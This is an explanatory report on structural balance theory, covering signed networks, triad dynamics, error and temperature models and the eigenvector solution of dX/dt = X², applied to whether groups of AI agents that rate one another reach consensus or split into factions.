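# Do AI agents that revise their attitudes toward one another reach consensus or split into factions?

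## What are consensus and factions among agents that judge one another?

A language-model agent is a large language model prompted to act, remember and communicate as a member of a group. Suppose four such agents share a software project: a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. After each exchange, the two agents involved record whether they now regard each other as good or bad partners, and they consult that record the next time they meet. Over many exchanges, the group can end up in one of three conditions. All the agents may regard one another as good partners. The group may split into two pairs, such as the planner and coder against the tester and reviewer, with good ratings within each pair and bad ratings between them. Or the ratings may keep changing for as long as the agents keep meeting.

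Whether the agents reach consensus or split into factions depends on how they revise their ratings of one another. Psychologists, mathematicians and physicists first studied this question for people and countries, in work known as structural balance theory. Its basic result, from the 1950s, is that if certain patterns never occur among any three members, then either the whole population is friendly or it is divided into exactly two hostile camps.

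### Attitudes and opinions

An attitude is one agent's friendly (positive) or hostile (negative) view of another, and sometimes it has a strength. An AI agent's attitude may be just a number in a memory file, and the term implies nothing about feelings. An opinion is an agent's position on an issue, such as whether the software is ready for release.

People who model opinions usually mean by "consensus" that all agents hold the same opinion on an issue. *Positive and Negative Relationships* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010), a textbook chapter on friendly and hostile ties, uses "mutual consensus" for a network in which everyone is friends. This report uses "consensus" only for the first outcome and calls the second, in which every attitude is positive, the all-friendly state.

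Agreement on an issue does not guarantee that agents rate each other well, or the reverse. The coder and the tester may agree that the release should wait and still rate each other badly, because the coder has twice broken the tester's scripts. Ratings can depend on reliability or on who took credit for what, and agreeing about a release date does not change either. The same can happen in formal models. *Structural balance in complex networks*, a review of the field by Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026), describes a model by Agbanusi and Bronski in which opinions and ties change together. In one of the model's stable end states, the agents agree on the issue, but some ties may still be negative.

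### Signed networks and the four triads

A signed network is a chart of a group's attitudes: a point for each agent, a line for each tie, and a plus or minus on every line. Four agents who all know one another have six ties. (Assume for now that attitudes are mutual, so that one sign per pair is enough.)

A tie between two agents can be friendly or hostile, but ties can be inconsistent with one another only among three or more agents. A triad is three agents and the ties among them. There are four kinds of triad if we ignore which agent is which. Multiplying the signs of the three ties, positive for friendly and negative for hostile, sorts the four kinds into consistent and inconsistent ones.

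| Signs | Product | In words | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | + | three friends | yes |
| + − − | + | two friends with a shared enemy | yes |
| + + − | − | one agent whose two friends are hostile to each other | no |
| − − − | − | three mutual enemies | no |

The idea that some of these patterns involve strain comes from the psychologist Fritz Heider, who wrote in 1946 about the attitudes within one person's mind. He considered a person P, another person O, and a third element X, which might be an object or an event. If P likes O and thinks X is bad, but O is responsible for X, P feels tension. P can resolve it by thinking better of X, thinking worse of O, or deciding that O was not really responsible. Heider expected the tension to remain if no change was possible.

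Heider's scheme also covers opinions, because X can be an issue. Two enemies and a proposal they both favour form a triad with one minus and two pluses. That triad is unbalanced, so on his account enemies can agree but find it uncomfortable. The early evidence for that discomfort was mixed. Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, describe a study in which Horowitz, Lyons and Perlmutter asked members of a discussion group about one another and about an event in the discussion. Members tended to think that people they liked shared their view of the event and that people they disliked did not. But they also clearly tended to think that others agreed with them, whether they liked those people or not.

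Cartwright and Harary extended the idea from one person's mind to a group, where the ties are the actual attitudes of many people and an outside observer can chart them. The difference matters for AI agents because one agent could have a consistent picture of its colleagues while the colleagues' actual attitudes were inconsistent.

Cartwright and Harary also insisted that having no tie is different from having a hostile one. Jordan had earlier asked people to imagine 64 situations and rate how unpleasant each one felt. He counted "has no sort of bond or relationship with" as a negative tie, and his unbalanced situations averaged 57 for unpleasantness, compared with 46 for the balanced ones. When Cartwright and Harary excluded every situation with such a missing tie, the gap widened to 66 against 39. They granted that Jordan's data did not allow a strict test. Jordan had also found that people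 disliked hostile ties even in balanced situations, so imbalance was not the only cause of unpleasantness. Similarly, a tester agent that has never dealt with the planner has no attitude toward it, and researchers should not code that blank as hostility.

### Why balance means one camp or two

A network is structurally balanced when every triad in it is balanced. Harary proved in 1953 that if every agent in such a network has a tie with every other, the agents fall into two sides, with only friendly ties within each side and only hostile ties between them. One of the sides may be empty.

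Easley and Kleinberg give a short proof. Take any agent, A. Put A and all its friends on one side and all A's enemies on the other. Everyone now has a place, because everyone is either a friend or an enemy of A, and A's own ties are already as they should be. The remaining ties need checking:

- Let B and C be two friends of A. If they were hostile to each other, A would have two friends at odds, which is an unbalanced triad. So B and C are friends.
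- Let D and E be two enemies of A. If they were hostile to each other, A, D and E would be three mutual enemies, which is also unbalanced. So D and E are friends.
- Let B be a friend of A and D an enemy. If B and D were friends, B would have two friends, A and D, at odds. So B and D are enemies.

No other ties exist, so this direction is proved. If A has no enemies, the second side is empty and every tie is friendly. The converse also holds, because three agents from the same side have three friendly ties, and any other three consist of two friends and a shared enemy.

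Factions, groups whose members are friendly to one another and hostile to outsiders, are therefore one of the two forms that perfect balance can take. Vaccario and colleagues make this point by distinguishing consistency from harmony. Easley and Kleinberg give the example of the European powers between 1872 and 1907, whose alliances shifted until they formed two consistent blocs, which then went to war. Imbalance is not always a fault. If a planner is on good terms with a coder and a tester who are at odds with each other, the triad is unbalanced, but the planner may be the only reason the other two still work together.

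The proof relies on every agent having an attitude toward every other. In a large population many agents never meet, and then checking triads is not enough. For example, four agents can form a ring in which A is friendly with B, B with C, and C with D, but D and A are hostile. The ring contains no triad, yet no division into two camps fits it, because the friendly ties put D on A's side and the hostile tie makes them enemies. Cartwright and Harary therefore defined a network as balanced when every cycle, a closed loop of ties of any length, has an even number of hostile ties. Antal, Krapivsky and Redner point out in *Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks* that the cycle test and the triad test agree on a fully connected network.

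### More than two camps

Groups also break into three or four camps, which structural balance does not allow. In 1967 the sociologist James Davis proposed a looser condition, now called weak balance, which forbids only the triad with two friendly ties and one hostile tie and so allows three mutual enemies.

The two cases arguably deserve different treatment. An agent whose two friends are at odds has a problem whenever it deals with either of them. Among three mutual enemies, any two have an opportunity to join against the third, but they may never take it.

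Only one of the proof's three checks, the one on A's enemies D and E, depends on the rule against three mutual enemies. Without that rule, A and its friends still form a camp hostile to everyone outside it, but any two of A's enemies can now be either friends or enemies. We can therefore set A's camp aside, pick any remaining agent, and repeat the process until no agents are left, with each round yielding one more camp. For example, six agents in three mutually hostile pairs pass the test because 12 of their 20 triads consist of two friends and a shared enemy, and the other 8 consist of three mutual enemies.

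Whether three mutual enemies are under strain depends on what a bad rating means. Easley and Kleinberg illustrate this with Epinions, a product-review site where users could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. Suppose A distrusts B, and B distrusts C. If the users are reviewing political books, distrust probably reflects political disagreement, so A has some reason to trust C. If they are reviewing electronics, distrust may mean "knows less than I do", in which case A should distrust C even more than B. Agents that score the quality of one another's work seem closer to the electronics reviewers. For them, "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" may be a bad guess, and weak balance is probably the better standard.

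### How rare balance is by chance

The proof also shows how many balanced patterns a fully connected group of n agents can have. A has n − 1 ties, and each can be friendly or hostile, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to set their signs. Those signs determine every other tie, because two agents must be friends if A regards them alike and enemies if it does not. The group therefore has exactly 2^(n−1) balanced patterns. *Social Balance on Networks* (2022) gives the same number. Since the group has n(n−1)/2 ties in all, it has 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns, balanced or not.

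| Agents | Ties | All patterns | Balanced patterns | Balanced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 8 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 1 in 64 |
| 10 | 45 | 2^45, about 35 trillion | 512 | about 1.5 in 100 billion |

With ten agents, nine ties are free and balance determines the other 36, so the chance that a random pattern of ties is balanced is the same as the chance of guessing 36 coin tosses in a row. Weak balance is more likely but still rare. Ten agents can form camps in 115,975 ways, so about 3 in every billion patterns are weakly balanced.

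So if ten agents end up balanced, chance is not a serious explanation when each tie is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly. But even odds may be the wrong comparison, because agents that mostly get along can all become friendly without any pull toward consistency. If each of the 45 ties independently has a 99% chance of being friendly, all of them are friendly about 64% of the time. At 90%, the figure falls below 1%, so this outcome is likely only when unfriendly ties are very rare.

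Of the 512 balanced patterns for ten agents, one is all-friendly and 511 are divided. In ten of the divided patterns, one agent opposes the other nine, and in 126 the group splits five against five. A rule for revising attitudes may lead a group to the all-friendly pattern far more often than one time in 512, because these counts don't measure how likely a group is to reach each pattern.

### What "pairwise updating" leaves open

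Saying that agents meet two at a time and then revise their attitudes leaves at least three things unspecified, and each can change how the process ends.

Whether triads become balanced depends partly on what the agents look at. If the coder rates the tester only on their past dealings with each other, the three ties in a triad change independently, and any balance comes from luck or from general good conduct. If the coder also considers how the tester gets on with the planner, the ties begin to affect one another. In a group of ten, each tie belongs to eight triads, so a change that balances one triad can unbalance others.

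Definitions of balance also differ on whether attitudes must be mutual. Ten agents hold 45 attitudes if every attitude is mutual, but 90 if each agent rates the others separately. Cartwright and Harary count any one-sided liking as unbalanced, so the same 512 patterns are balanced, but out of 2^90 possible patterns instead of 2^45. Other researchers score one-way ties differently, and Vaccario and colleagues warn that calling a network balanced means little without saying which definition is used.

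Timing also affects whether attitudes settle. Suppose the coder likes the tester, the tester dislikes the coder, and each returns whatever attitude it last received. If they revise in turn, the first to revise matches the other, and neither changes again. If they revise at the same time, they keep swapping attitudes forever.

Whether agents split or all become friends can also depend on when they revise their attitudes. For example, three agents might start as mutual enemies and all follow the maxim that an enemy's enemy is a friend. If one pair revises first, those two become friends, the third remains an enemy of both, and nobody has a reason under the maxim to change again. If all three pairs revise at once, each pair has an enemy in common, so all three agents become friends.

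## What happens when agents repair one relationship at a time?

In the simplest models of changing attitudes, a group repairs one relationship at a time. The physicist Antal and colleagues published two such models in 2005. In both, every agent knows every other, and each pair is either mutually friendly or mutually hostile. The models differ in how much of the group each repair takes into account, which affects how fast the group settles and whether it can get stuck before then.

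### Repairing a triad without looking further

In the simpler model, local triad dynamics, each step goes as follows:

1. Pick three agents at random and look at the ties among them.
2. If the triad is balanced, leave it alone.
3. If exactly one tie is hostile, make it friendly with probability p. Otherwise, pick one of the two friendly ties at random and make it hostile.
4. If all three ties are hostile, pick one at random and make it friendly.

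Suppose the planner is friends with the coder and the tester, who are at odds. Then p is the chance that the coder and the tester make up, and 1 − p is the chance that the planner falls out with one of them. At p = 1/3, all three relationships are equally likely to change.

Changing one tie balances the triad being repaired, but in a group of ten that tie also belongs to seven other triads, and each of those switches from balanced to unbalanced or the reverse. Antal and colleagues compare this to a couple breaking up, after which their friends may have to rethink their relations with each of them.

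Whether such a group becomes friendlier depends on how often steps add friendly ties and how often they remove them. Let f be the share of ties that are friendly, and suppose the group is very large, with its hostile ties scattered at random. Then 3f²(1 − f) of the triads have exactly one hostile tie, and (1 − f)³ have three. A step adds a friendly tie if it reconciles the one hostile pair in a triad or if it hits three mutual enemies. It removes one if it breaks up a friendship. So, per step:

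- gains = p × 3f²(1 − f) + (1 − f)³
- losses = (1 − p) × 3f²(1 − f)

The share stops changing when the two are equal. Dividing both by (1 − f) and collecting terms gives (1 − f)² = 3(1 − 2p)f², and therefore

f = 1 / (1 + √(3(1 − 2p))).

This holds for p up to one half. At p = 0.25, for example, the root is √1.5, or about 1.22, and f is about 0.45. When p is one half or more, the only steady state is f = 1, in which every tie is friendly. The share of unbalanced triads can be calculated from f.

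| p | Friendly ties in the long run | Unbalanced triads in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 51% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 65% | 49% |
| 0.49 | 80% | 39% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0% |

The last column is surprising. For most values of p below one half, about half the triads are unbalanced at any moment, even though the group keeps repairing them. That is as many as if coin tosses had set the ties. On average, each repair unbalances as many triads as it balances.

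When hostile ties are rare, almost every unbalanced triad has exactly one. Repairing the triad makes that tie friendly with probability p and makes a friendly tie hostile with probability 1 − p. The threshold is therefore one half, with hostile ties dying out if p is above it and multiplying if p is below. A group that picks which tie to change without bias (p = 1/3) does not drift towards general friendship.

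The derivation assumes that the signs of different ties are independent. Antal and colleagues showed that in a very large group, signs that start out independent stay independent. Their simulations with 64 and 256 agents matched the formula.

### Why a finite group always ends balanced, and how long it takes

Given unlimited time, a finite group always reaches balance if p is above zero. It then stops changing, because the rule has nothing left to repair. Every unbalanced triad contains at least one hostile tie, so there is always some chance that the next repairs all turn hostile ties friendly. Ten agents have 45 ties, so at most 45 such repairs in a row would balance the group. Such a run may be very unlikely, but its chance never falls to zero, so it will eventually happen unless the group reaches balance another way first.

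In the simulations, groups with p below one half ended in two hostile camps, whatever their starting attitudes. When p was one half or more, the chance that all the agents ended up friendly quickly approached 1 as the group grew.

The time this takes varies enormously. Antal and colleagues count one unit of time as one step per tie, so 45 steps for ten agents, and give these growth rates for a group of N:

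| p | Time to balance grows like | From 10 to 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | exp(N²) | the exponent quadruples |
| exactly 1/2 | N^(4/3) | about 2.5 times as long |
| above 1/2 | ln N / (2p − 1) | about 1.3 times as long |

These rates describe how the time needed grows with the number of agents, not how long it actually is. If ten agents with p below one half needed e⁵ units of time, or about 150, twenty would need e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

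Antal and colleagues call their reasoning for the first row a "crude argument". Suppose ten agents are one wrong tie away from balance. All eight triads containing that tie are unbalanced. At p = 1/3, the next repair fixes the wrong tie only one time in three. Otherwise it flips a correct tie, and the number of unbalanced triads rises from 8 to 14. So a group close to balance tends to move away from it. The counts of balanced patterns in the previous section support the same conclusion. If the group moves more or less at random, it reaches a balanced pattern only by chance, and the share of patterns that are balanced shrinks roughly as exp(−0.35N²).

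At exactly one half, a calculation based on the average number of hostile ties gives a time to eliminate them that grows as N⁴, far slower than in the simulations. The actual number fluctuates so widely that it can reach zero long before the average does. Accounting for these fluctuations lowers the estimate to N^(4/3), in line with the simulations.

When p is below one half, the result that a group always ends balanced is true but nearly useless for large groups. The attitudes of fifty such agents would keep changing for as long as anyone watched. Five agents can reach balance much sooner, because 1 in 64 of their possible patterns is balanced.

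### Forbidding changes that make things worse

The other model, constrained triad dynamics, picks a tie at random instead of a triad. Flipping the tie would switch every triad that contains it between balanced and unbalanced. If more than half of those triads are unbalanced, flipping the tie reduces the total number of unbalanced triads, so it flips. If exactly half are unbalanced, it flips with probability one half. If fewer are, it doesn't flip.

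This version has no p. It settles quickly, in a time that grows only with ln N, and the outcome depends on how friendly the group was at the start. Antal and colleagues found three ranges in their simulations:

- With up to about 40% friendly ties at the start, the group split into two camps of nearly equal size.
- Between about 40% and 65%, it still split, but the camps became more and more unequal as the starting share rose.
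- Above about 65%, everyone became friends.

A rough calculation explains part of this. If ties are independent and 70% of them are friendly, a hostile tie is in an unbalanced triad whenever the other two ties have the same sign, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A friendly tie is in an unbalanced triad only 42% of the time, so hostile ties are more likely to flip. The same holds at every other starting share except 50%, where the two figures are equal, so by this calculation alone every group would become all-friendly.

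A group that starts with mostly unfriendly relationships splits because the share of friendly ones has to pass through 50% as it rises. At that point the general push towards friendship vanishes, and small chance differences matter. Some division of the group into halves will have slightly more friendship within the halves than between them, and the rule enlarges that difference until there are two camps. This argument implies a threshold of 50% for avoiding a split, but in simulations the threshold is near 65%. Antal and colleagues say they have no detailed understanding of the gap.

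According to Vaccario and colleagues, Krawczyk and colleagues mapped every pattern of relationships and every permitted change for groups of up to seven agents. When all starting patterns were equally likely, all balanced end states were equally likely too. Seven agents have 64 balanced end states, so their chance of all ending up friendly is 1 in 64.

The price of forbidding bad changes is that a group can get stuck in a jammed state, an unbalanced arrangement that no permitted change can improve. The simplest has nine agents in three camps of three, with friendship inside each camp and hostility between camps. Of its 84 triads, 27 are unbalanced, namely those with one agent from each camp. Every possible change makes things worse:

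- Take two enemies from different camps. They share seven triads. Four of these are balanced, because the third agent belongs to one of their own camps, and three are unbalanced, because it belongs to the remaining camp. If the two made peace, the total would rise from 27 to 28.
- Take two friends from the same camp. All seven of their triads are balanced, so a quarrel would raise the total to 34.

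The six agents in three mutually hostile pairs from the previous section can still change their relationships. Any two enemies share two balanced and two unbalanced triads, so making peace would leave the number of unbalanced triads unchanged, and the rule permits such a change half the time. Antal and colleagues proved that strictly jammed states exist only for nine agents and for eleven or more.

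The three camps of three are stuck only under structural balance. Weak balance allows three mutual enemies, so by that standard the camps have nothing left to repair.

Jammed states far outnumber balanced ones in large groups, but groups rarely end up in them. In the simulations, the chance of jamming quickly went to zero as groups grew, except when every tie started out hostile, in which case it fell slowly. A jammed group can also be easy to free. If two enemies in the nine-agent example make peace despite the rule, peace between one of them and another member of the other's camp then reduces the number of unbalanced triads, and further reductions can lead to two camps of six and three. The local rule makes moves like that first one all the time, so it never jams. Vaccario and colleagues describe a compromise rule by Chatterjee and colleagues that picks an unbalanced triad and flips whichever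 of its ties belongs to the most unbalanced triads, even if the total number of unbalanced triads rises. In a group where everyone knows everyone, this rule always leads to balance eventually.

### Errors, missing ties and fixed ties

Both models assume that agents carry out their rule without mistakes. Physicists represent mistakes by a "temperature" T, where zero means none and a high value means that agents choose almost at random. Malarz and Hołyst (2019), in *Comment on 'Mean-field solution of structural balance dynamics in nonzero temperature'*, have each pair count the third parties that both regard alike and subtract those they regard differently. If the difference is D, the pair becomes friendly with probability

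e^(D/T) / (e^(D/T) + e^(−D/T)).

For example, if two agents in a group of ten agree about six of the other eight, D = 4. They become friends 99.97% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 4, and 60% at T = 20.

To estimate how much error an all-friendly group can tolerate, let x be the average tie, counting friendly as +1 and hostile as −1. If ties are independent, D averages (N − 2)x², and a steady state must satisfy x = tanh((N − 2)x²/T), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. One solution is x = 0, an even mix of friends and enemies. A stable friendly solution exists only while (N − 2)/T exceeds about 1.716, so the critical temperature is about (N − 2)/1.716. The formula gives 13.4 for 25 agents, 28.0 for 50 and 464.9 for 800, compared with 11.5, 26.5 and 463.5 in the simulations.

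When the temperature, which sets the error rate, rises past a critical value, the share of friendly ties drops suddenly from about 90% to half. Lowering the temperature again does not bring the friendly state back. A group that starts from random attitudes forms two camps, but only below a second, lower temperature. Between the two temperatures, a friendly group stays friendly and a random one stays disordered, although both follow the same rule and make errors at the same rate.

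Larger groups tolerate more error partly because the model sums the influence of third parties. Each one contributes a full unit to D, so the pressure on a tie grows with the group. If agents averaged over third parties instead, the critical value would be about 0.58 at any group size. Vaccario and colleagues report that modellers disagree about this. Malarz and Kułakowski argue that social influences accumulate, while Manshour and Montakhab prefer to divide by the number of triads. Dividing this way makes the critical temperature shrink as the group grows and might explain why large real networks are not balanced.

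Missing ties also weaken the pressure. *Paradise-disorder transition in structural balance dynamics on Erdös-Rényi graphs* (2024) finds that when each possible tie exists with some fixed probability, the critical temperature is proportional to the square of that probability. A third party can influence a pair only if it has ties to both, so removing half the ties removes three quarters of the influence. Fifty agents would then lose the all-friendly state at a temperature of about 7 instead of 28. In the simulations in *Thermal properties of structurally balanced systems on classical random graphs* (2022), dense groups lose balance abruptly as errors increase, while sparse ones lose it gradually.

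With the local rule, missing ties can help agents reach balance. In a triangular grid, where each agent has ties only to its six neighbours, every tie belongs to two triads. A repair therefore either passes the imbalance to the neighbouring triad or, if that triad was also unbalanced, removes both imbalances. *Universality class of triad dynamics on a triangular lattice* notes that the number of unbalanced triads never rises and that the grid always reaches balance. *On the dynamics of Social Balance on general networks* (2008) proves that, at p = 1/3, a wider class of such networks ends either balanced or with exactly one unbalanced triad. The time to balance grows at most with the cube of the number of triads, much more slowly than exp(N²). But this depends on agents making no errors. Vaccario and colleagues report that, in simulations of the temperature model on the same grid, any temperature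 above zero destroyed balance.

Ties that never change can rule out some outcomes. One permanently hostile tie in a group of ten makes the all-friendly state impossible and leaves 256 of the 512 balanced patterns, all of which split the group. Three permanent ties that form an unbalanced triad make balance impossible. Without fixed ties, a jammed state cannot have more unbalanced triads than balanced ones, because any tie whose triads are mostly unbalanced would flip. Vaccario and colleagues report that fixed ties can push a group past that limit, and that this takes far fewer fixed ties when they are placed deliberately than when they are placed at random.

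### What the assumptions would mean for software agents

None of these models was designed for software, so the parallels in this subsection are interpretation.

The probability p would correspond to how readily agents reconcile, which might come from their training or from an instruction to assume good faith. But the local rule lets a repair change any tie in the triad, and a software agent can usually edit only its own ratings. If two of its friends are hostile to each other, it can drop one of them but cannot make them reconcile. Vaccario and colleagues describe a version by Górski and colleagues with this restriction, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. When hostile ties are rare, the agent making the repair is the mutual friend in one third of cases and has to break a friendship. In the other two thirds it is one of the two enemies, and makes peace with probability p. Friendly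 ties therefore increase on average only if two thirds of p is more than one half, which means p must be above 0.75. At p = 0.6, a group with a shared record that any agent could correct would become all-friendly, while agents with private ratings would keep quarrelling for a very long time.

The constrained rule requires much more information. To reconsider one tie in a group of fifty, an agent would need 96 other ratings, two for each of the 48 third parties. A shared, up-to-date ratings board could supply them, but agents that know only what they remember from their own conversations could not follow the rule.

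Outdated information causes a separate problem. Hummon and Doreian (2003), in *Some dynamics of social balance processes*, describe a seven-person network that is one change away from balance. It would become balanced if either person 1 befriended person 2 or person 2 turned against person 4, but if both happen at once, it is as unbalanced as before. If persons 1 and 2 each know only about their own change, both believe the network is balanced and see no reason to act. Software agents that work in parallel and update their memories late could easily make the same mistake.

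Errors might come from misread messages, lost memories or the randomness in a language model's output. The setting that controls this randomness is also called temperature, but it differs from T, because an agent with the setting at zero could still misjudge a colleague every time.

Missing ties would result from how a developer divides the work, but fewer ties don't necessarily help a group settle. Vaccario and colleagues describe a model by Oishi and colleagues in which agents judge others by how they treat third parties, much as in a reputation system. Groups with very few or nearly all possible ties settled quickly, but those in between could keep changing for a very long time. Their estimate of this middle range, applied to fifty agents, runs from about 15% to 98% of possible ties.

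Fixed ties are probably the easiest to create by accident. A developer might tell the reviewer never to trust the coder's work, hoping for stricter reviews. If the agents also try to keep their attitudes consistent, that instruction pressures every other agent to side with the reviewer or the coder.

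## What happens when all attitudes shift together?

The models in the previous section treat each tie as either friendly or hostile and change one tie at a time. But attitudes also vary in strength, and a whole group may revise them at once. *The Heider balance* (Kułakowski, Gawroński and Gronek, 2005) proposed a model with both features. The model is deterministic, so which camps form depends only on the starting attitudes. *Analysis of a Continuous-time Model of Structural Balance* (Marvel, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2010) solved a version of it exactly and showed how to predict each agent's camp.

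### A rule for attitudes with strengths

Put the attitudes in a table X with one row and one column per agent. The entry x_ij is agent i's attitude towards agent j. Its sign has the same meaning as before, and a number further from zero means a stronger attitude. Assume for now that attitudes are mutual, so x_ij equals x_ji. The model is

dX/dt = X²,

which for a single tie means

rate of change of x_ij = the sum, over every agent k, of x_ik × x_kj.

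Each third party k pushes up the tie between i and j if i and j regard k alike, and pushes it down if they don't. The push is the product of their attitudes toward k, so k counts for more when both feel strongly about it. The sum also includes i and j themselves, because the table's diagonal holds each agent's attitude toward itself, which Marvel and colleagues suggest reading as self-confidence. These self-attitudes start at zero in the examples below.

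Take two groups of three agents. In both, agent 1 is friends with agents 2 and 3, who are hostile to each other.

| | Time | Tie 1–2 | Tie 1–3 | Tie 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| | 1/6 | 4 | 0 | −2.25 |
| | 0.3 | 37.5 | −12.5 | −17.2 |
| Group B | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| | 1/6 | 4 | 2.25 | 0 |
| | 0.3 | 37.5 | 17.2 | 12.5 |

At the start, the weak friendship between agents 1 and 3 in group A gets a push of 3 × (−2) = −6 through agent 2. The friendship between 1 and 2 gets a push of only −2, and the hostility between 2 and 3 gets +3. So the friendship between 1 and 3 turns hostile, agent 3 becomes the outcast, and from then on the three ties reinforce one another. In group B, the hostile tie is the weakest, so it turns friendly and all three agents become friends.

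In any unbalanced group of three whose self-attitudes start at zero, the tie closest to zero reverses, unless another is equally weak. For example, if three mutual enemies have ties of −3, −2 and −1, the two with the −1 tie join against the third. The strengths of the ties therefore determine whether enemies reconcile or friends fall out, whereas the probability p determined this in the local rule of the previous section.

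### Why the leading eigenvector names the camps

If X were a single number x, the equation dx/dt = x² would have the solution x(0)/(1 − x(0)t). A positive x grows faster the larger it gets, and it becomes infinite at time 1/x(0). The solution for a table has the same form:

X(t) = X(0)(I − X(0)t)^(−1).

Here I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the power −1 means the inverse, which plays the role of division for tables. For tie 1–3 in group A, the formula gives (1 − 6t)/(1 − 14t² + 12t³). The numerator reaches zero at t = 1/6, when the friendship ends, and the denominator reaches zero at about t = 0.312, when the attitudes become infinite.

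Eigenvectors explain why the final pattern always has at most two camps. An eigenvector of X is a list with one number per agent. If an agent multiplies its attitude toward each other agent by that agent's number and adds up the results, the sum is its own number times a factor, called the eigenvalue, that is the same for every agent. Group A has the eigenvector (1, 1.22, −0.45) with eigenvalue 3.20. For agent 2, the sum is 3 × 1 + (−2) × (−0.45) = 3.9, which is 3.20 times 1.22.

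A table of mutual attitudes among n agents is a sum of n such patterns, each weighted by its eigenvalue. Marvel and colleagues showed that under the rule the patterns stay fixed and only the weights change. A weight that starts at λ becomes λ/(1 − λt) at time t, just as a single number would. Group A's three weights start at 3.20, 0.91 and −4.11. By t = 0.3 they are about 81, 1.3 and −1.8. The largest positive weight reaches infinity first, at t = 1/3.20, or about 0.312, and by then the other patterns are negligible.

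Only the leading pattern is left, in which the tie between two agents is proportional to the product of their numbers in the eigenvector. Two agents are therefore friends if their numbers have the same sign and enemies if the signs are opposite. In group A, agents 1 and 2 are friends, and both are enemies of agent 3. Group B has the same leading eigenvalue, so its ties reach infinity at the same time, but its eigenvector is (1, 0.82, 0.37). These numbers are all positive, so all three agents are friends.

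The argument needs a positive largest eigenvalue, no second eigenvalue equal to it, and no zeros in the eigenvector. If self-attitudes start at zero, the eigenvalues add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless every tie is zero. The other two conditions can fail, but only through exact coincidences:

- With ties 1–2 = 1, 1–3 = 2 and 2–3 = −1, the leading eigenvector is (1, 0, 1). Agent 2 belongs to neither camp, because its friendship and its enmity are equally strong.
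- Three mutual enemies with ties of exactly −1 have two equal largest eigenvalues. Nothing favours one alliance over another, and all three remain enemies.

The jammed group of nine in the previous section, split into three camps of three, is an example of this coincidence. If all its ties have strength 1, two patterns share the largest eigenvalue, 5. A slight difference in the strengths breaks the deadlock, usually by merging two camps against the third.

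Marvel and colleagues also tested the model on two real splits. The first was in a karate club, where Zachary had counted how many social settings each pair of members shared before the club divided. The counts include no negative values to represent hostility, so Marvel and colleagues subtracted 0.58 from each, the smallest amount that put 33 of the 34 members on the right side. They report that many other conversions give the same division, but choosing the amount by its result still weakens the test. The second split was the Second World War. Given 1939 estimates of how inclined 17 countries were to align with one another, the model put all but Denmark and Portugal on the correct side. The method that Axelrod and Bennett designed for these data missed only Portugal.

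### How average friendliness decides the outcome in large groups

For large groups, Marvel and colleagues drew the starting ties independently from distributions that are symmetric about a common average μ, with a standard deviation of σ. With n agents, they found:

| Average starting attitude | Outcome | What they proved | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | All friendly | One camp holds all but a vanishing share of agents, or everyone if σ < μ/2 | about 1/(μn) |
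| Zero | Two camps of similar size | The whole result | about 1/(2σ√n) |
| Negative | Two camps of similar size | Two camps if σ < −μ/2; the similar sizes come only from simulations | about 1/(2σ√n) |

When the average attitude μ is positive, the pattern in which everyone has the same number has an eigenvalue of about μn, because each agent's attitudes add up to about that much. Chance differences between ties produce patterns with eigenvalues of up to about 2σ√n. As n grows, μn eventually exceeds 2σ√n, however small μ is, so mild general goodwill may unite a large group even if it fails to unite a small one. For example, suppose μ = 0.1 and σ = 1. With a hundred agents, μn is 10 and 2σ√n is 20, so chance differences probably split the group. With ten thousand agents, μn is 1,000 and 2σ√n is 200, so the group becomes friendly.

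When the average is exactly zero, every division is equally likely. Reversing the sign of every tie between any set of agents and the rest gives a starting table that is as likely as the original and leads to the same camps, except that those agents have changed sides. The camps therefore form as if each agent picked one by tossing a coin. A hundred agents will form camps of between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, and ten agents have a 1 in 512 chance of all becoming friends.

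General hostility splits a group but doesn't determine who joins whom. The shared pattern now has a large negative eigenvalue, so it fades, and every other pattern has agents on both sides. Nearly every pair of agents has many enemies in common, which makes all the ties friendlier by about the same amount. Marvel and colleagues conjecture that this continues until the average hostility is gone, and that the differences between ties then determine the camps, as they do when the average starts at zero.

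With symmetric distributions, an average of zero means that half the ties start out friendly. Under Antal and colleagues' constrained rule, about 65% had to start out friendly for everyone to become friends. *Some recent attempts to simulate the Heider balance problem* reports that, in simulations of a bounded version of the model, the outcome changes from two camps to one at an average of 0.036. The comparison of μn with 2σ√n would predict a threshold slightly above zero for a group of limited size.

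Larger groups also settle sooner, whereas under the local rule with p below one half, the time grows very rapidly with group size. Kułakowski and colleagues simulated groups of up to 500 agents whose attitudes averaged zero. Every group reached balance, in a time that shrank as 1/√n. But this speed depends on adding up the pushes from third parties, and modellers of errors also disagree about whether to add or average them. If agents average the pushes, every time in the table is multiplied by n. The time to infinity is then about 1/μ at any group size when the average attitude is positive, and it grows as √n when the average is zero.

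### When one agent likes another and the other does not

So far every attitude has been mutual, which hides a choice between two rules. Suppose Bob wants to revise his attitude towards John. Under the influence rule, he asks everyone else what they think of John, adopts his friends' views and reverses his enemies' views. Under the homophily rule, he asks John what he thinks of everyone else, and warms to John if they agree. As equations:

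- influence: dX/dt = X², which adds up x_ik × x_kj
- homophily: dX/dt = XXᵀ, which adds up x_ik × x_jk

The table Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. If attitudes are mutual, X and Xᵀ are the same, so the two rules are too. Otherwise, the two rules can lead to very different outcomes.

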